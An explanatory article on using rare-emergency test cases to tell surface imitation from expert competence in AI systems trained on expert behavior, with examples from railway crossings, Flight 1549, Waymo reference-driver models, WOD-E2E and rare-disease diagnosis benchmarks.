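# Testing with rare emergencies whether a model has learned what experts do

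## What rare-emergency tests are meant to find out

Many AI systems learn a job from people who already do it well. A driving model trains on recordings of skilled drivers, and a model that answers medical questions trains partly on what doctors have written. Such a system may match those people on ordinary days. Rare-emergency tests check whether it would also act as they would when something goes badly wrong, especially when the usually correct response would be wrong. Routine performance is little help in judging this, because emergencies make up a tiny part of the work and an even smaller part of the records.

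At railway crossings, NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, tells drivers to stop 15 feet short of flashing lights or lowered gates, and never to drive around a gate that is coming down. A driver can follow that advice for forty years and be right every time, unless the car is already on the tracks when the gates drop. In that case, the lights and gates are the same as on any other day, but the right response is close to the opposite. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *railroad crossing safety* advises drivers already on the tracks to keep going even if the lights start to flash or the gates come down. If the gates have already trapped the car, experts say to crash through one or to get out and run, according to an Associated Press story that SMART-TD, a transport workers' union, passed on to its members.

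The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, describes a taxi stranded on the rails downtown on November 17, 2026, with the gates down and the lights flashing. The car broke through the gate arm in reverse and cleared the tracks, and no report mentions a train hitting it. This was roughly what human drivers are advised to do, though a good driver would not have stopped there. The entry, which is based on press reports, does not record whether the car's software or a remote worker chose to reverse, or how Waymo trained the software. The case therefore illustrates the emergency, but we can learn very little about imitation from it. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* recounts a similar incident in March of that year, when an empty Waymo stopped between the tracks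 and the crossing arm while a train went by.

Suppose a model has learned to drive only from recordings of good drivers on uneventful trips. In every recording with a lowered railway gate ahead, the car stands still. If the model's own car were on the tracks with the gate down, it might stay put because it has only seen cars stand still at lowered gates, or it might drive off the tracks because it has somehow learned that the gate is meant to keep cars away from trains. Its behavior at ordinary crossings would be the same in either case.

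### Learning from what experts do and from what they write

An expert-imitating system is a model trained wholly or partly to reproduce what skilled people did or wrote in their work. The research field is called imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The model learns from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert doing the task.

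Behavior cloning is the simplest method. It trains a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. Write oᵢ for an observation, aᵢ for the action the expert then took, and π(aᵢ | oᵢ) for the probability that the model gives to that action. In the usual version, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) sets out, training minimizes

−Σ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

over all the recorded pairs. The sum falls as the model gives more probability to what the expert did. Nothing in it represents what the expert was trying to achieve, and a wrong prediction in an empty car park costs as much as an equally wrong one on a railway line. Other methods do go after the goal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis separate learning "how" an expert acts from learning "why", and the second is the business of inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the objective behind the behavior.

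Driving systems and robots learn from recorded actions. Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. SmolVLA, a small model of this type, learned from fewer than 30,000 episodes of robot demonstrations, most of them on a single kind of robot, according to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026). Few systems now rely on imitation alone. The robot model π0.6 also uses reinforcement learning, which favors actions that lead to good outcomes, according to *ReCoVLA* (2026).

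A language model that advises on patients first learns to imitate experts' written accounts of their work, in textbooks, guidelines and case reports. These accounts cover a different selection of events from recordings. Doctors write up strange cases because they are strange, while a dashboard camera records whatever happens in front of it. Developers then train the model further by reinforcement, rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate well. After this stage, nobody can attribute a good or bad emergency response to imitation alone. A test result therefore means little without a description of how the developers trained the system, or a note that they have not made this public.

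People hoped to clone skilled operators long before these models existed. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, held that people with real-time control skills usually cannot explain them, but that a learning program can build rules that behave similarly if it gets enough recordings of an expert's inputs and outputs. Researchers began with pole-balancing and went on to flight simulators. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the 1992 "Learning to Fly" experiments, in which Claude Sammut, Donald Michie and two colleagues had three people fly the same simulated route 30 times each, from take-off to landing. The flights yielded about 90,000 recorded events. A program turned each pilot's share into decision trees, which then flew the plane very smoothly because the program had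 pruned away the pilots' inconsistencies and their corrections after lapses of attention. But the trees could fail when starting conditions changed or the flight was disturbed, and outside the range of the training data, Bain and Sammut wrote, "the clone can fail entirely". They attributed this to the trees tying situations to actions with no representation of goals. Isaac and Sammut, in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, later built a system that learned goals as well as control skill and could apply what it had learned to a route with new maneuvers.

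### Why the records hold so few emergencies

The simplest reason for these tests is that emergencies seldom happen. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) estimates that a car driving at human level would have one fatal crash about every 100 million miles. At that rate, a company with a million miles of recordings would have about a 1% chance of having recorded one.

Skill makes the shortage worse because skilled people avoid situations they would have to recover from. The Texas crossing advice tells drivers not to enter unless they can get all the way across without stopping, so a driver who follows it never has to show how to escape from between the gates. Robot datasets have the same gap because the people who build them mostly keep successful runs. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* notes that these datasets contain comparatively little about recovering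 from failures. *ReCoVLA* describes the result, a robot that can do the normal task but may lack the correction it needs after losing its grip on an object.

Even when the records include an emergency, they may leave out what the expert noticed. In Sammut and colleagues' experiments with pilots, the simulator logged each movement of the stick, but a pilot reacts to a sudden event at least a second after it happens, and often prepares for where the aircraft is about to be. Bain and Sammut concede that there was no way of knowing what the stimulus had been, so the experimenters made a rough guess by pairing each action with the state of the plane a little earlier. Such a guess is good enough for an uneventful flight, but in an emergency, what the pilot noticed may be the only thing that distinguishes the case from an ordinary one.

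A corner case is a situation that is unusual in itself or that combines ordinary conditions in an unusual way. The San Diego crossing is the second kind, since lowered gates and cars on tracks are each common. The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together are not, though Liu and Feng complain that people use the phrase without a clear definition. If there were 10,000 kinds of driving emergency and each occurred on one trip in ten million, some emergency would occur on about one trip in a thousand, and a demonstration of one kind would leave the other 9,999 untested. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations that they have no script for as the service spreads to 15 US cities and beyond.

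An average score can hide a model's failures in emergencies. Suppose 100 of 100,000 recorded decisions are emergencies. Model A makes the expert's choice in all 99,900 ordinary cases but in none of the emergencies, and scores 99.9%. Model B gets every emergency right but 200 ordinary cases wrong, and scores 99.8%. Choosing the model with the higher average would mean choosing A. The average is even less informative when emergencies are rarer. If one decision in a million is an emergency, a random sample of 100,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing none.

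The same imbalance also hinders training. Each training step uses a sample of the data to estimate how to adjust the model. Liu and Feng consider the case where only a fraction ρ of the examples carries information about safety, while the rest contribute nothing on average but are just as noisy. They prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the uninformative examples contributed exactly zero. If ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. The assumption about noise fits the beginning of training best, so this figure should not be read as a forecast for a finished model. Still, a model may have learned nothing from a few emergencies in its training data.

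### How small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

An imitator can also get into trouble without any outside cause, through compounding error, in which its own small mistakes lead to larger ones. Behavior cloning trains a model on the situations that the expert reached. Suppose a model driving a car steers slightly too far left. The next camera image then differs a little from anything in the demonstrations, so the model's next action is likely to be a little worse, and the car drifts further.

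Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad it can get. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give, let a model disagree with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. Then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

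where J is the expected total cost. The square comes from the way one error spoils the steps after it. In the bad case the model is lost after its first mistake and gets everything wrong from then on, so a mistake at step t ruins T − t + 1 steps. Adding up ε(T − t + 1) over the whole run gives about T²ε/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, that is about 5 wrong steps, where independent errors would have produced 0.1. An open-loop test, in which the model's response does not affect what happens next, misses this drift, and it takes a closed-loop test, in which it does, to bring it out.

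How much of this worst case carries over depends on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. With choices among separate items, such as the next word of a text, the error grows at most polynomially, and the right training objective can sometimes remove that growth. Predicting several actions at once and using demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations can help robot builders avoid the exponential growth.

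Another remedy is to train the model to recover after it strays from what the expert demonstrated. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, an algorithm in which the learner acts, an expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and their answers are added to the training data. The process then repeats. *InfraVLA* (2026) uses a method derived from DAgger for robot navigation. After the robot has left the demonstrated path, a supervisor (in simulation, a route-planning program) takes over, and the way back becomes new training data. A system trained this way has practiced recovering, but mainly from its own drift. Its training data won't include gates closing on a stationary car unless that happened during a practice run.

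### Two explanations of the same good record

A model that does well on ordinary days may have learned either surface imitation or expert competence. Surface imitation means reproducing experts' usual responses to familiar cues without having learned what makes those responses right. Expert competence is the ability to respond as a good practitioner would, including when the usual response is wrong. The flight-simulator clones were clearly doing surface imitation, but whether newer systems are is an open question. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis argue that a model that learns the patterns in an expert's behavior also gets better at unseen situations, provided they share some structure with familiar ones. A driving model built on a language model may also have been trained on written advice about being trapped at a crossing, even if its driving recordings include no such case.

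If a car is 15 feet short of a lowered gate at a rail crossing, both surface imitation and expert competence predict with near certainty that it will wait. Seeing it wait therefore doesn't show which explanation is true, and neither would a thousand more such crossings, because evidence favors one hypothesis over another only to the extent that the two gave it different probabilities. If the car is on the rails, surface imitation predicts that it will stay where it is, while expert competence predicts that it will leave.

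A probe is a test case chosen because surface imitation and expert competence should lead to different responses. A rare or difficult case is not necessarily a probe. A moose on the road is rare in most places, but braking, the usual response to an obstacle, is normally right, so a model that brakes has shown only that it can recognize an obstacle. Thick fog is hard to drive in, but both surface imitation and expert competence should lead the model to slow down.

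The crossing example also shows the limits of a single test. Training might have taught a model one extra rule, to drive forward whenever the gate is down and the wheels are on the rails. That model would pass, but on another day it would drive through the gate into a cyclist waiting on the other side, where a competent driver would have backed out the other way. A pass is evidence of expert competence only to the extent that surface imitation would have failed, which depends on the surface rules the model could plausibly have learned. Predicting what a competent model would do also takes care, because even the short advice for trapped drivers gives two answers, to crash through the gate or to get out and run, and an empty robotaxi can only do the first.

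## Establishing what experts do in an emergency

Before testers run a probe, they have to decide which response, or range of responses, would count as good. This is the reference standard against which they will judge the model. They should write it down before anyone sees what the model does. People who have just watched a car reverse through a railway gate and escape will easily think of reasons why reversing was right, just as they would easily think of reasons why it was wrong if a train had hit the car.

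Testers can judge a model's response against what one expert did, what a panel of experts considers acceptable, or whatever produces a good outcome. The same response can pass by one of these standards and fail by another.

### Three ways to judge Flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after taking off from LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Three and a half minutes later, captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched the Airbus A320 in the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), reconstructs what the crew did almost second by second.

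One possible standard is what Sullenberger did, which has advantages over the official procedure. The airline's checklist for losing both engines was three pages long, and Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet. Flight 1549 never got much above 3,000, and the crew had time for about a third of the list. Right after the bird strike, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, which was a step the crew never reached in the checklist. A grader who went by the checklist's order would have marked him down for this, but the NTSB found that starting the unit kept the power on and preserved the flight computers' protection against stalling.

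Requiring a model to copy everything the crew did would also be a mistake. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that, unknown to anyone in the cockpit, were too badly damaged to recover. A model that skipped the attempt would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts. One crew's actions can't show what else another good crew might have done.

Judging actions by their outcome avoids this problem but invites hindsight bias. In April 2009, investigators used simulators at Airbus's training center in Toulouse to find out whether the plane could have reached a runway. In 15 usable runs, the pilot turned toward an airport immediately after the engines lost thrust, and eight of those runs landed successfully. Five of the seven attempts on LaGuardia's runway 13 succeeded, as did two of six on its runway 22 and one of two at Teterboro, in New Jersey. CBS News reported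 that the plane "could have made it back" to LaGuardia, though it added that ditching had been the better choice.

Investigators had fully briefed the pilots in Toulouse on what was about to happen. In one further run, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognize the problem and choose what to do, and the attempt failed. A single run is weak evidence, but the real plane was down to about 1,650 feet a minute after the strike, so any delay would have used up altitude it needed to reach a runway. Sullenberger told investigators that turning toward LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". The NTSB concluded that ditching had offered the best chance of survival.

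A computer might need much less than 35 seconds to decide, and a standard for a model could take this into account. But it shouldn't depend on information that nobody could have had at the time, such as whether the engines would restart. Even an immediate turn worked in only about half the runs, so if testers judged a decision by the outcome of a single run, the same decision could easily pass in one test and fail in another.

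Judging by outcomes can also make a driver who does nothing look competent. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in ahead. When they removed the driver's reaction from the simulation, the cars still did not touch in 14 cases.

For most probes, a panel of experts is the best source of the standard, as long as its members see the case only up to the moment of decision and say which responses would be acceptable at that point. But experts who have hours to deliberate may demand more than anyone could manage in three minutes. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, also warn that experts may avoid disagreeing with each other for professional reasons, and that organizations often measure expertise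 by rank or years of service, which don't always reflect skill.

### Asking experts how they decided

Testers need to know both what an expert did and why, because the reasons show which changes to a case should change the response. These reasons are hard to learn by asking general questions. Klein and MacGregor argue that much of an expert's routine knowledge has become automatic and unconscious, while a completely novel problem turns the expert into a novice. They therefore ask about unusual incidents between these extremes that the expert handled well because of experience.

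Their technique is the critical decision method, an interview about one real incident. In its basic form, it goes like this:

1. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident, usually from the last three months, in which someone less experienced might have failed. Incidents in which the expert made a mistake are useful too.
2. The expert tells the whole story, with few interruptions. A fire commander, for instance, starts from the moment the alarm came in.
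3. Together they build a timeline of what the expert noticed and did, often with a map that the expert draws.
4. The interviewer goes back over the timeline and asks when the expert's understanding of the situation changed, and what changed it. The color of the smoke may have shown how hot a fire was, or the commander may have realized that it was too late to put the fire out and time to evacuate the building.
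5. The interviewer then asks about each point where someone could have acted differently. What were the options, and why did the expert reject the others? What would have happened without the action? What might a less experienced officer have done?

The last question is especially useful for writing probes, because the answer is often a good guess at what surface imitation would do. One fire commander moved a crowd back after remembering an earlier fire where a billboard's supports burned away and it crashed into the street. A tester could write a probe in which a crowd stands at a normally safe distance from a fire but beneath a billboard. A system that had learned only the usual distance would leave the people there.

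The method has also worked in medicine. Interviews with paramedics produced a list of the cues they used to recognize heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared. Testers could use such a list to write cases that include the cues but not the standard symptoms. Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor later listed evaluating expert systems, an older kind of AI program, as one use of the method.

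The interviews also support the recognition-primed decision account of how experts decide under time pressure. According to Klein and MacGregor, experts in the field rarely report comparing several options. They recognize a situation as typical of some kind, so they know what to expect, what to watch and what to do first. In the simplest case, they act at once, as when a commander sees that a laundry-chute fire has spread through the top floor and calls for more crews. With a little more time, they imagine carrying out the action before committing to it. In the hardest cases, the first idea fails this check and they move on to the next. One commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass rejected the usual harness, then another standard piece of equipment, and settled on a ladder belt.

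If this account is right, an expert differs from a surface imitator in noticing that the usual response won't work and looking for another. A good probe is therefore more like the overpass case than the laundry chute case.

The evidence for the account comes mostly from what experts remember afterwards, but an expert might compare two options in a second and not remember doing so. Klein and MacGregor call their analysis of decision points "largely inferential", and they do not claim that deciding in this way gives the best result. Testers can use the interviews to find cases and possible answers, but other experts should check those answers.

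### Experts who have learned only the drill

Experienced people may also have learned how to respond to an emergency but not how to recognize one. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested this in their 2013 study *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, a 2015 news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they knew from training. All 18 responded correctly to each one.

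The researchers also presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from those in training, and the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They knew the procedures, because they had carried them out without fault in the familiar version. Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills give pilots no practice in recognizing the many forms an emergency can take. This fits the recognition-primed account, in which a trained response is of little use until something brings it to mind.

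The study had only 18 pilots, all flying one type of aircraft, so it can't show how common the problem is among experts. But if testers had accepted these pilots as experts because of their perfect scores in the familiar drills, and recorded whatever they did in the unfamiliar versions as the right answer, the reference standard would have contained critical errors. Developers may also be tempted to fill the gap in a model's training data with recordings of drills. A model trained on them might learn to handle the familiar drills but still make critical errors in unfamiliar versions, as the pilots did.

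### Computer models of a good driver

No panel can judge thousands of conflicts in a driving test, so some testers use a reference-driver model, which simulates on a computer how a certain kind of human driver would respond. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes a human could have prevented. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats competence and care as separate requirements. A careful driver notices risks in time, and a competent one handles the car well when the situation is already critical.

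Olleja and colleagues compared both UN models with the real drivers in their 38 near-crashes. One model begins to react only when the other car has moved more than 0.375 meters from the middle of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds, however fast the other car is moving sideways, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It braked in 34 cases, later than the real driver in 27 of them, and crashed three times. The other model predicts where both cars are heading. It never crashed, but it braked before the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

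The real drivers had avoided all 38 crashes, which is partly a result of how the researchers chose the events. Their selection probably made little difference, because only three of the 685 original events were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues suspect that the group was average or somewhat worse. A standard based on the late-braking model could therefore excuse crashes that ordinary people avoid, and one based on the early-braking model could blame a car for crashes that no human would have prevented.

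Waymo has its own model, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its reaction time depends on how the situation develops. Waymo (2022) says it uses the model to evaluate new software releases, and notes that no human driver is always this attentive. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts based on real fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and NIEON prevented 10. Waymo has not published the full details of how it trained the software.

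NIEON sets a stricter standard for attention than any human standard, but it doesn't account for how the car got into the conflict. It starts each conflict with the same speed and position as the car it is used to judge, so if that car was going too fast, NIEON is too.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows why it matters to establish what experts do in an emergency. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped cars near a school. She reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, while the company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) places the crash in a 25-mph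 school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time.

A small difference in starting speed could have mattered a great deal. If braking takes a car from 17 mph to 6 mph over some distance, the same braking over the same distance would stop a car that started at just under 16 mph. The modeled human, who lost only 3 mph, would have had to start at just under 10 mph to stop. If Waymo's comparison gave that human the car's starting speed, it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school.

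Waymo (2026) has since introduced a model called ReD, for Reference Driver, which it says can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. ReD is based on research by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver predicts what other road users will do, at first assuming that they will mostly follow the rules. As events turn out worse than predicted, a measure of surprise builds up. When it passes a threshold, the program looks for a new plan, which may be to brake, swerve or do both.

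The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond to a car braking ahead and to an oncoming car crossing into their lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a scenario where a car fails to yield at an intersection, and they report that it again closely matched human behavior. They didn't train a model on recordings of human drivers, partly because such recordings contain few narrow escapes. A reference driver trained that way could have the same gap as the system it was meant to help evaluate.

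Three kinds of conflict are only a small part of the long tail, and the other car in these simulations never responds to what the driver does. A model that chooses between braking and swerving also wouldn't help much with the car trapped at the railway crossing, where the driver has to decide whether to break through a gate.

### What to do when experts disagree

Suppose five driving instructors are asked about that trapped car, and three would drive forward through the gate, one would back out, and one would get out and run. Grading by majority vote would fail a model that backed out, perhaps for no good reason. Averaging their answers would be even worse, because the average of driving forward and backing out is staying on the tracks.

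When instructors disagree, testers should find out why. The description of the case may leave out a fact, such as how close the train is, and the instructors may have made different assumptions about it. Testers can then add the fact and ask again. If several responses are reasonable, the standard should accept all of them. The Rater Feedback Score, a measure for driving models, similarly compares a model's path with several paths that people have rated.

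Sometimes one expert has noticed something that the others missed. Klein and MacGregor suggest that one person is more expert than another if they consider everything the other considers, and more. The instructor who would back out may be the only one who saw a cyclist waiting beyond the gate, in which case a vote would discard the best answer. Each expert should therefore write down a response and the reasons for it before the group discusses the case, and be free to change it afterwards.

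Some disagreements will remain, but a probe may not need a single best answer. All five instructors agree that nobody should stay in the car on the tracks, which is enough to detect a model that waits there because the gate is down.

Other experts, who haven't seen the answers, should then take the same probes as the model, with the same information and a realistic amount of time. The briefed pilots in Toulouse expected an emergency every time, so the probes should be mixed with ordinary cases to avoid this. Physicians have taken mARC, a test of this kind for medical models.

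The experts' results make the model's score easier to interpret. Suppose a panel has agreed on the answers to 20 probes, and a model gets 14 right. The model has done as well as experts working under the same conditions if they average 14, but not if they average 19. If almost every expert fails the same probe, the panel should look at it again. The case may leave out a cue that people would have had in real life, or the experts may have learned only the drill, as the 747 pilots had.

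## Choosing real rare cases and checking what the model has already seen

Real records are a natural source of test cases, because nobody can object that a recorded event couldn't happen. But a model may have already learned from accounts of the same event. The NTSB's report on Flight 1549 dates from 2010, and a large language model has probably been trained on many accounts of the landing. If testers gave it the same emergency, it might choose the river because those accounts describe a river landing. This problem is called contamination, which means that the model's training included the test material. A right answer then no longer shows how the model would handle an emergency it hasn't seen.

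### Mining driving logs for rare events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of unusual situations that Waymo built from its own driving logs. The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, from both autonomous and manual driving. It is for end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car.

The logs already had automatic labels for the objects around the car, their movements and the road layout. Waymo's engineers wrote rules that searched these labels for situations such as another vehicle cutting across the car's lane. They also used Gemini, Google's language and image model, to search for scenes with particular unusual objects. Reviewers then watched the results and threw out the ordinary driving. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic searches kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. The reviewers kept about 30%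 of that, or roughly 2,070 miles, which is 0.03% of the original total.

Xu and colleagues describe the dataset as covering events with a frequency below 0.03%, but this figure is the share of miles for all kinds of events combined. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles, and would meet about two dozen events if each takes up a sixth of a mile (20 seconds at 30 mph). An experienced driver has therefore dealt with many of these situations, though a few, such as a roadside fire, might never come up in a lifetime of driving.

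Waymo sorted the segments into 11 clusters. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* lists what the searches looked for in each:

| Cluster | Examples of what the searches looked for |
|---|---|
| Construction | Road closures that change the route, uniformed people directing traffic |
| Intersection | Turns with poor visibility, drivers running lights, rails and cable cars |
| Pedestrians | People hidden by obstacles or weather, or behaving unexpectedly |
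| Cyclists | Groups of cyclists, cyclists losing control |
| Multi-lane maneuvers | Passing blocked vehicles, merging on a freeway |
| Single-lane maneuvers | Overtaking on a narrow road, open car doors |
| Cut-ins | Vehicles cutting across the car's path |
| Foreign object debris | Animals, large boxes, broken glass, floods, roadside fires |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or need the car to pull over |
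| Spotlight | Unusual objects found with Gemini |
| Others | Anything that fits none of the above |

Most of these segments don't work as probes as they stand, because the usual response to, say, a large box in the road is also the right one. A police officer waving cars through a red light would make a better probe, because a model that had learned only to stop at red lights would stay stopped. Testers have to work out, for each segment, what a model that only imitated surface behavior would do.

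Mining can also miss the cases that testers most want. A rule that searches automatic labels can't find a hazard that the labeling software failed to detect, and a driving model with similar weaknesses might well miss the same hazard. Xu and colleagues mention that a flock of birds is hard to label. Gemini can find objects that the rules miss, but only if someone thinks to search for them. Both searches could easily miss corner cases made of ordinary parts, such as a stationary car and a lowered gate.

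The trial shows how much of the mined driving was really unusual, but not how much unusual driving the searches missed. Testers could estimate this by having people watch a random sample of the discarded miles, but this would be slow. Even if the searches had missed as many unusual miles as they found, a reviewer would have to watch about 3,000 discarded miles, on average, to see one. Searches also can't find events that no camera recorded.

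To compare WOD-E2E with other datasets, Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how rare each scene was, from 0 to 100. The top tenth of WOD-E2E averaged about 93, and the dataset scored well above the others throughout. But these ratings measure how unusual a language model judges a scene to be, which may have little to do with how often it happens. They may also favor driving models built on Gemini, because Gemini could recognize the scenes it rated as unusual, and those models may handle such scenes better than other rare ones. The baseline model for WOD-E2E is a version of Gemini Flash fine-tuned only on the dataset's own training segments, and Google has not published full details of Gemini's earlier training.

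Of the 4,021 segments, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Some cities appear only in the test segments, so a model can't pass just by memorizing streets. But all three groups came from the same searches, so a model trained on the training segments has seen other examples of the kinds of event in the test. Its score shows how well it handles new cases of familiar kinds.

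KITScenes LongTail includes some situations that are common on real roads but rare in an older dataset, nuScenes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,000 nine-second scenarios, which were recorded over two years on routes with many construction zones and intersections. Of these, 400 are kept for testing. Besides accidents and road closures, the dataset includes driving at night, because about 88% of nuScenes scenes are in daylight, and overtaking at over 100 km/h, because speeds in nuScenes only reach about 60 km/h. These are sensible tests for a model that has learned to drive only from nuScenes, since it has seen few or no examples of them. But a model trained on other recordings may have seen many fast overtaking maneuvers at night.

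### Rare in the clinic, common in print

A disease that is rare in clinics can be common in medical journals, because doctors publish unusual cases. A family doctor may never see a patient with a certain genetic disorder, but a model trained on those journals may have read about dozens. The best-studied tests of this involve diagnosing rare diseases. Most of these cases aren't emergencies, and many wouldn't work as probes, but they show how hard it is to establish what a model has already seen.

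Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, tested seven language models on the cases of 5,213 patients from 726 publications. The patients had 378 different diseases, with an average of about 14 patients per disease. The researchers reduced each case to a list of standard findings, 16 on average, and used a program to turn the list into a short description. The models never saw the original wording, which makes it harder for them to recall a published report but doesn't rule it out.

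The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, put the correct diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases and in its top ten in 36.8%. Exomiser, an older kind of program that compares a patient's findings with a database of diseases, did so in 35.5% and 58.5%. o1-preview dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. The low scores suggest that having the cases in print didn't make the test easy, but the models may still have been trained on the reports. OpenAI has not published o1-preview's full training data.

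Hospital notes are messier. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,000 patients from a large collection of hospital records and used a language model to search their notes for rare diseases. The model found possible mentions in 223 patients, and medical students confirmed them in 145. These patients had about 128 recorded findings each, most of which may have had nothing to do with the rare disease. The researchers tested five models with downloadable weights, whose developers have not released their full training data. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first for 20.3% of the 192 diagnoses and in its top ten for 40.1%.

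These results are surprisingly close to those for o1-preview on published cases, but they don't show that hospital notes are no harder, because both the models and the diseases were different. Comparing the same system on both kinds of case is more useful. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, reviewed 15 studies and give results on both kinds for DeepRare and RareSeek. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested a third system, RaDaR.

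| System | Published or other public cases | Hospital records | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 23.6% | Not tested | First answer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not tested | 20.3% | First answer |
| DeepRare | 73% | 29% | First answer |
| RareSeek | 39.2% | 68.4% | First answer |
| RaDaR, given a list of findings | 48.2% | 29% to 56% at three hospitals | Any of five answers |
| RaDaR, given the full notes | Not tested on the same cases | 48% to 84% at four hospitals | Any of five answers |

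DeepRare did far worse on hospital records than on published cases, as one would expect if it had learned mainly from published text. RareSeek did far better on hospital records, but its developers had fine-tuned it on data from the same institution. RaDaR's results depended heavily on whether it got the full notes or only a list of findings. So the source of a case doesn't determine how hard it is, and a drop in performance from published cases to hospital records doesn't prove that a model memorized the published ones.

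The proportion of very rare diseases also matters, and it varies widely between test sets of rare diseases. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that about 53% of the diseases in a later version of the collection that Reese and colleagues used affect fewer than one person in a million. In a set of Chinese cases, the share was 1.7%, and a language model without special tools put the right diagnosis first in 64.5% of the cases.

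Hospital records have a gap like the one in driving logs. Eiz AlDin and colleagues could find a rare disease only if a doctor had written it down, so their test would miss patients whose disease nobody recognized, and those patients might be the best test cases.

A case can also contain clues to its answer. The findings in MIMIC-RD come from discharge summaries. Doctors write these with a diagnosis already in mind, which may influence what they mention. Chen and colleagues cut off each hospital record just before it first named the disease. In WOD-E2E, raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to react, so a model given the car's recent path may simply continue braking that has already started. Testers should end each case before the expert's response begins.

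### Diseases with no real cases in the training data

A model may still have learned about a disease from synthetic cases even if its training data contains no real case reports of it. Chen and colleagues trained RaDaR on 49,170 real cases and 104,666 synthetic ones, which they wrote mainly to cover diseases with few or no real cases.

To make a synthetic patient, a program started with up to three typical findings from Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases. It added less common findings, made some findings vaguer, left some out and mixed in a few misleading ones from similar diseases. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a case description without being given the disease's name, and corrected the description once it had the name. The researchers made up to 30 such patients for each disease.

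Only 3.5% of diseases affecting fewer than one person in a million had a real case in the training data, but 32.8% had a real or synthetic one. A tester who checked only the real cases would have counted many diseases as new to the model even though it had been trained on 30 synthetic patients with each.

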